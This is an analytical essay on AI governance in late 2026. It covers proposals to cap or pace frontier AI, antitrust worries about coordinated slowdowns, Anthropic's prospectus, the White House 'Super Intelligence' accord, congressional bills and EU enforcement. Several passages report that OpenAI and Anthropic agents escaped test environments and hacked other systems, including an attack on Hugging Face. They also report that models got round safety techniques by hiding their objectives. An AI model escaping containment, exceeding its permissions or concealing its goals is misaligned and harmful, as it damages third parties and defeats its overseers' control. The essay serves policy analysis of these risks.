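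Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They value competition because it brings progress and choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and they accept that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. But they want people to keep control of their own future. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

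That goes further than the usual worry about misalignment. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. If Altman and Brockman are right, careful alignment isn't enough, because people could lose control even to a system with exactly the goals its developers intended. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles they draw from this. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

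A cap requires a measure. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI would partly use perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. To calculate it, a tester looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over all *N* pieces:

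perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

If a model gives every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely answers. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and a developer can track it throughout pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. But scores are comparable only if every developer uses the same test material and allows for differences in how models divide up text. Perplexity also misses much of what makes an agent dangerous. Later training through rewards can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A cap would therefore also need direct tests of dangerous abilities. Pachocki proposed using other measures alongside perplexity.

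Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the memo a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since Pachocki didn't say where the first cap should be or when it should take effect, and a cap that a company can raise itself doesn't restrict it much. An evolving limit could still restrain companies if someone outside them decided when the safeguards were good enough. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed, and says OpenAI will probably find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

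Other leaders were less specific. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hardly anyone would reject that principle, and Hassabis's own July proposal for a body that could slow the industry had more substance. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation." Elon Musk backed the general direction of Amodei's September plan, as he had backed a pause in 2023, but his AI company's poor safety record is a reason to be cautious about his support.

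### Why companies want legal cover to slow down together

Competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between rivals. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include a joint promise to hold back better products. In 1969 American car makers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

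Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses, so even a company with sincere motives has reason to be careful.

The law still allows any company to slow down on its own. Companies may also lobby Congress together for a law, obey it once it passes, and share much of their safety research. It is unclear whether they may privately agree to train or release models more slowly. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI was asking Congress whether such coordination could be illegal.

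A week later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) of having already coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit isn't proof of an agreement, but it shows that the companies' legal worry was more than an excuse.

AI companies went beyond asking for clarity and approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and suggested another way to organise safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of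 Commerce asked contributors whether a joint slowdown needs special protection, or whether existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow cooperation on safety.

The suspicion is reasonable because a joint slowdown could be profitable even if AI were harmless. Suppose two companies spend heavily on training each year, mostly to take customers from each other. If both agree to cut that spending by two-thirds, neither loses customers and each keeps the savings, while subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. A regulator looking only at the companies' spending could not tell this cartel from a sincere safety agreement.

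A narrow exemption could require the companies to show what they did with the extra time, expire after a fixed period, and exclude any discussion of prices. A law that imposed the speed limit directly would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement among themselves. This is an advantage of Amodei's plan over caps that developers adopt by private agreement.

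### Too heavy or too weak

Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on the fixed costs that rules would impose on makers of small custom models. Amodei's June proposal covered only models above a threshold of computing power, and his November principles apply to frontier models. Most small custom models should therefore be exempt, unless a law counts an adapted copy of a frontier model as a new one. Congress could settle that when it defines which models the law covers.

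Two of Amodei's other positions fit poorly with the capture theory. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted rules only to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points. The theory fits his positions on testing and evaluators better, since Anthropic already has both and some of its competitors would have to start from nothing.

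Sacks also dared the companies to slow down voluntarily. They usually answer that restraint by one company gives rivals the lead and does little for safety. Gan's model only partly supports this, because one laboratory's restraint in the model still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. A company that believes the danger is as large as in that model has a reason to do more alone than Anthropic has done, even if a law would work much better.

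Karpf's question about who pays embedded evaluators matters more now that METR works inside Anthropic. METR used OpenAI's models for free during its earlier investigation, which shows that an evaluator can refuse a fee and still not be fully independent. Amodei cites bank supervisors as his precedent. If Congress followed that precedent closely, a public agency would choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, and could bar them for several years from taking a job with a company they had inspected.

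LeCun has long objected that safety laws would kill open models, and Zuckerberg thinks concentrated power is the greater danger. A waiting period alone need not harm open models, because it could let a company publish a model right away and only delay the company's use of it in its own research. The company would then have to wait while anyone who downloaded the model could use it at once. The government's power to block releases is a greater threat to open models, since a cautious official might refuse any model that couldn't be recalled once released. Zuckerberg's worry applies most to caps that a few leading companies set for one another. A public rule with published thresholds would leave those companies less discretion.

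Other critics think the proposals barely slow anything down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but revised this to 85 after learning that Anthropic itself would wait only 14 days before using a new model for capability research. Häggström wants the car to stop. He assumes that six more generations of models would lead to the critical point, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

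Lifland wants a pause and an international deal because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. If China were determined to race whatever happened, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. In the meantime he prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to determine reliably which models are safe enough.

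Much of this disagreement is about what kind of problem alignment is. Mowshowitz says Amodei has to treat it as a matter of doing the job well, with good testing, good security and moderate caution. If that is right, a year or two could be enough. But researchers may still lack a basic scientific understanding of how to align a superintelligence, and good management won't produce one by a deadline. Amodei accepts that very many people could die if developers fail. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. He can give that estimate and still call the risks manageable only if he expects many developers to make the wrong choices.

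### What restraint has cost so far

Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of its motives than its essays are. The table lists the main acts of restraint after the Hugging Face attack, with Lifland's median estimates of delay.

| Act | Date in 2026 | Likely price | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training | July; the largest run was still on hold in late August | Later models | Mostly OpenAI's word |
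| Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators | Promised in September, agreed with METR in October | Staff time and unwelcome findings | METR's reports, except what Anthropic redacts |
| Anthropic delays pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks | Moved from November to January | Dangerous abilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Little, without access to the company |
| Anthropic holds back a model's full internal use and pauses general releases | Disclosed on 30 November | Slower research and some lost sales | Release dates, but not the original plan |
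| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capability research | Announced on 30 November | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Little, without access to the company |

A six-week delay to training gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic keeps to the wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, but Amodei calls it an experiment.

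The delay may still have made the company safer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell how much the fixes helped without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. An embedded evaluator could check both statements.

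OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and postponed its share offering. Outsiders can see that neither the model nor the shares went on sale, but not why. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, which limits how many sales it could have lost by shelving the earlier model. Companies also postpone share offerings to wait for a better price, so the postponement is poor evidence of concern about safety unless OpenAI can show that safety was the reason.

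Anthropic went ahead with its own offering and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that it raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that Musk's SpaceX set in June. The shares opened 34% above the offer price of $83, fell below that price the following week and stood at $98.85 on the morning of 30 November, up about 8% that day.

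Restraint appears to cost Anthropic little. The company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). To take an invented figure, if delaying releases cut its sales by 5% for six weeks, it would lose about $390 million. Its shares rose on the morning of 30 November, adding roughly $130 billion to its market value. The essay may not have caused the rise, but there is no sign that investors saw the delays as a serious loss.

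### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait after recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. The Straits Times links the gap to investor pressure, but shareholders have little formal power over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, describes a special share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose most of the directors, and Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's leaders could therefore have chosen a longer wait without asking ordinary shareholders.

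The stronger pressure comes from the company's spending commitments. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing about $131 billion in hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Even with the money from the offering, nearly $600 billion has to come from future sales or new investment. To meet these commitments, the company needs better models to sell, regardless of its voting rules.

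By his reading, Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it must use AI to speed up its own research or lose to its rivals, and that, apart from admitting evaluators, it will not slow down alone. In September Amodei had written that companies should pursue self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". The two statements are compatible if people stay in charge of the research, because Amodei objects only to a loop without human oversight. But the prospectus shows that Anthropic has a strong interest in defining human oversight loosely. The 14-day wait, announced a month later, went slightly further than the prospectus had suggested.

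The prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. Nolan quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and gives some more specific disclosures:

- Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
- The models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic may become less able to measure how well it has aligned them.
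- The whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophe.

Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors can sue over a danger the prospectus left out. The general warning about humanity is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. The admission about measuring alignment is more informative, because it concerns a specific weakness in the product and gives customers a reason to hesitate. It also supports Lifland's doubt about rules that depend on judging whether each model is safe.

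The prospectus is poor evidence for the theory that Anthropic uses fear as marketing. Mowshowitz found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly in it and tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. If talk of extinction attracted investors, we would expect Anthropic to have emphasized it when raising money from them. The November essay appeared after the sale, so it can't have raised the offer price, though it could affect the value of shares that founders and staff still own.

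### Staff unease and the question of motive

Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen say that Amodei's essay confirmed part of this report, including the delays. "Many" could mean a small minority of the companies' thousands of employees, and outsiders can't examine the models. But the employees had a financial reason to keep quiet. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, notes that Anthropic's staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price when the report appeared.

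An act of restraint is stronger evidence of sincerity the less likely an insincere company would be to do it. A company that cared only about profit might well delay a training run by six weeks, because the publicity could be worth the delay and nobody could check the original schedule. It would be less likely to let outsiders inspect its work and publish their findings, to disclose that it may be losing the ability to measure alignment, or to ask for a law that left it open to lawsuits and stricter state rules. These actions are the best signs that Anthropic means at least some of what it says, although it could still choose what METR published and has not had to operate under such a law.

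The small scale of its voluntary measures doesn't show that it is lying either. A company that sincerely feared disaster but thought it useless to slow down alone would behave much like one that was lying. But if Congress took up a bill with a 60- to 90-day wait, a company that wanted the wait would help to pass the bill even if its own models were about to gain most from self-improvement, while one that wanted only the publicity would support the principle and lobby for exceptions.

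## September to December 2026: how governments answered

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, President Trump promised that the US government would not limit AI development. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), he rejected calls for "guardrails" and predicted "unbelievable growth". He also described a race with China that would have a winner and a loser.

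A government may do little after a warning because it is unable to act, because it is unwilling to take on an industry it depends on, or because it has concluded that rules would do more harm than good. Trump gave the last reason for his refusal, arguing that restrictions would reduce growth and might let China win.

Trump's claim that the United States was "leading by a lot" weakens that argument, because a country with a long lead can delay for a month or two and stay ahead. A delay is riskier if the lead is short, as Meta and Anthropic believe. But Trump also opposes federal AI legislation more generally, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The race doesn't explain his opposition to rules that would hardly slow anyone down.

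### The White House accord

On the same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, so the accord covers today's frontier models. It has two pages, one of them for signatures. In *KI-Weltuntergang wird durch moralisch-bindende Selbstregulierung verhindert*, Beckedahl (2026) puts the text at about 300 words.

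Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that its models do not hack other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
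3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

American companies already have a similar system for their accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened internal controls and the role of independent directors in overseeing auditors. But the law also created a public body to inspect the auditors and set criminal penalties for executives who knowingly certify false accounts, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The AI accord has none of these safeguards. Each company hires its own auditor, the findings go to its own board, and nobody has to publish them. A company that ignores the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", faces no penalty.

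The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set the standards for these checks. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

The accord addresses a real weakness. The Future of Life Institute had found that almost no company got a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, so an outside auditor would be new for most of them. An auditor who had asked OpenAI in June whether its monitors were running during hacking tests might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The accord's other parts add less because, as NPR noted, the companies were already taking some of those steps or had promised to.

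According to Stan's *‘This is a start’* (2026), Zuckerberg pitched the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A text drafted by a regulated company deserves suspicion, though this one requires so little that it would hardly keep out smaller rivals. The greater worry is that companies accepted it to head off a stronger law. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing they would ever do. Amodei signed it and asked for a binding law two months later, so Anthropic, at least, did not treat the accord as a substitute for one.

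### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
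| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying |

A company could meet all the December deadlines by appointing people and announcing a plan. The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish, and its commitments remain voluntary. Its dates still make compliance easier to check than under the 2023 White House commitments, because reporters can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor, and which one.

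Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, is a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that opposed California's SB 1047. The accord gives these officials no power to punish a company that misses a date, though they can embarrass it.

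In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a professional auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, so that careless firms don't undercut careful ones. Suppose one firm charges $1 million to read a company's safety documents and another charges $8 million to test its systems (the figures are invented). If either audit satisfies the accord, a company that wants only to comply will hire the cheaper firm, and the careful one will have to cut its standards or lose the work. This is the same kind of race to the bottom that auditors are supposed to prevent among AI developers. An auditor has an obvious interest in rules that exclude cheap competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

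### The case for self-policing

Trump told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves. He also said outsiders would find it very hard to inspect such complex models. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused AI. Vance also preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety, because companies also develop technology that makes AI safer.

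A serious version of this case is that developers understand their models better than any official does and can change a safeguard in a day, whereas a regulation may take years. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that freedom to innovate also covers work on safety and security. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns without a government order. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the framework a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions unanswered.

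The point about complexity is weaker, because the accord itself relies on an outside auditor. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic produced useful estimates. Inspecting frontier models is slow and needs specialists, which is a reason to give inspectors time and access.

Police and intelligence agencies are much better suited to catching criminals who use AI than to preventing accidents. The main US hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers, including about safety.

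The most important criticism of the accord came from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, a company could ask its auditor to examine only the models it sells. The auditor could then truthfully report that every control worked without examining research models the company does not intend to sell. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an OpenAI model of this kind. Wheeler had already argued, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest.

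On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the attack. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. If the report is accurate, managers who wanted speed overruled staff who could see the problem. The accord's board committee might help in such a case, since staff would report to directors as well as managers, but only if the directors were willing to delay a product.

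The government's own reviews are also hard to check. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework officials use to review frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The coalition praised the administration's efforts but objected to the process being confidential. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell how carefully officials examine the models.

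### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed rules that would bind companies. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted an AI Safety Board. His proposal would require developers to give access to a model 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch bill. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence.

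Warner's plan for access before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. The plan's incident reports might have done more, depending on what counts as an incident. A 30-day rule that covered the internet use OpenAI's staff noticed in late May would have alerted officials about two weeks before the attack. But if the reporting period began only when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, on 19 or 20 July, the law would have changed nothing, because the company's disclosure on 21 July would have met even the 72-hour deadline.

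A kill switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. About eight days passed between the start of the break-in and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Switching off a model also does not stop copies that have left the developer's computers. Sanders's ban would avoid these problems by stopping development earlier, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

Two Republican senators represent the main objections to bills like these. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued at a hearing in May 2025 that the United States should beat China by innovating faster rather than by adopting European-style regulation. His model was the internet in the 1990s, which grew quickly under light rules. That September he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from existing federal rules if they explained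 how they would manage the risks.

Cruz's argument about costs is considered and has some force for ordinary products. A chatbot that gives a bad recipe does little harm, and its developer can fix the error. But Cruz's comparison with the early internet assumes that lawmakers will have time to correct mistakes, so it is a poor guide to an accident that people can't reverse.

Rand Paul of Kentucky has long argued that unelected officials make laws that Congress should vote on. His REINS Act would stop any major federal regulation from taking effect until both houses approved it. For AI, this principle would prevent a safety board from quietly expanding its own powers, a reasonable fear after the government's treatment of Anthropic. It would also make the rules slow to change. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had already made a House task force's December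 2024 report on AI obsolete. If Congress must approve every important technical rule, some rules will be out of date before they take effect.

None of the three bills had become law by early December. Johnson called consensus on AI "elusive", and Duball said Congress was at an impasse. An impasse differs from a considered rejection of the bills, because many members may want some law but disagree about which one, or about whether it should override state laws. Trump's opposition made agreement less useful, because Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in both houses to override a veto.

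The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities, which will be able to hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's consent. To pass a law, they will still need either his signature or many Republican votes. Bills that the old Congress hasn't passed will lapse, so their sponsors will have to start again.

### Courts and the European Union

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June without waiting for Congress. Eight more state attorneys general sued in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the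 whole industry.

A lawsuit lets a state act under existing law, and a judge can order a company to change its conduct as well as pay. The company can also answer in public, which limits the kind of official pressure that worries people who distrust the state. But a court can decide only the case before it, and these cases concern harm to users. A win for the states would not establish how a developer should contain an unreleased model.

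A separate class action over the Hugging Face attack comes closer. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. If a court agreed, developers would have a strong reason to isolate their tests. But a ruling might take years, and Amodei's warning concerned the next 6 to 12 months.

The European Union has powers that American officials lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $67 billion, roughly Anthropic's pace in the third quarter,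 the maximum would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum under California's SB 53.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

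The Commission's powers may not cover the problem. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption applies to research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not to tests in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether a supposedly sealed test became a real-world one when the agents escaped.

European lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack, which shows that governments don't always wait for a disaster. But in July 2026 they amended it to postpone its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement against Anthropic and OpenAI also costs Europe less than it would cost the United States, since most of the lost profits and jobs would be American. The Commission's willingness to investigate them is therefore weak evidence of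 how it would treat a large European developer.

### A pact and a hotline

British prime minister Andy Burnham wants a global pact on human control of AI. Governments have made broad statements of this kind before. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Fifteen months later, at the Paris summit, the American and British governments refused to sign a joint declaration. A principle is easy to endorse because it doesn't specify which model a government must stop, or give anyone a way to check that it has done so.

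Part of Burnham's difficulty is that Britain can regulate the models that companies offer to British customers but can't control training in California or Beijing. A pact could start negotiations toward such control, but later agreements would have to add thresholds and inspections.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. If AI agents from one country accidentally attacked a power grid in the other, officials could explain that nobody had ordered it and share what they knew about stopping it. This could keep an accident from becoming a military crisis. The channel would not prevent the accident itself, and the agreement doesn't require either country to slow AI development or admit inspectors.

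Trump did not want to go much further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said. The headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) contrasts that refusal with the progress at the summit. Being ahead is a reason not to share secrets, but it doesn't protect American networks from a Chinese accident that spreads to them. A leader who expects to stay ahead also has more to offer in a negotiation than one who has lost the lead.

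### The pause that the government did request

The administration's objection to a slowdown has at least one exception. In early December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) adds that the agency wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets.

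This request makes it hard to argue that American officials can't recognise a technical danger or respond to it quickly. They may have made a considered judgement, because a pause in one field is far less disruptive than a slowdown in all AI research, and the harm from a broken code is easy to describe. Or the government may act mainly when its own secrets are at risk. If the first explanation is right, but not if the second is, the administration should also consider a narrow pause when the danger falls mostly on the public, for instance on experiments with agents that have just broken out of a test and attacked another company.

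The companies' answer also shows the weakness of a request, which is that it leaves them to decide how far to go, just as the accord does. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they announced no pause. They said that the cryptographic weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. These steps may achieve much of what the agency wanted.

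They may have had good reasons. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully but not slow down, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. People need to know a code is weak before they can replace it. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it also reads foreign communications, so a weakness known only to it and two companies is valuable to it. The same request would have been more credible from an agency that doesn't break codes.
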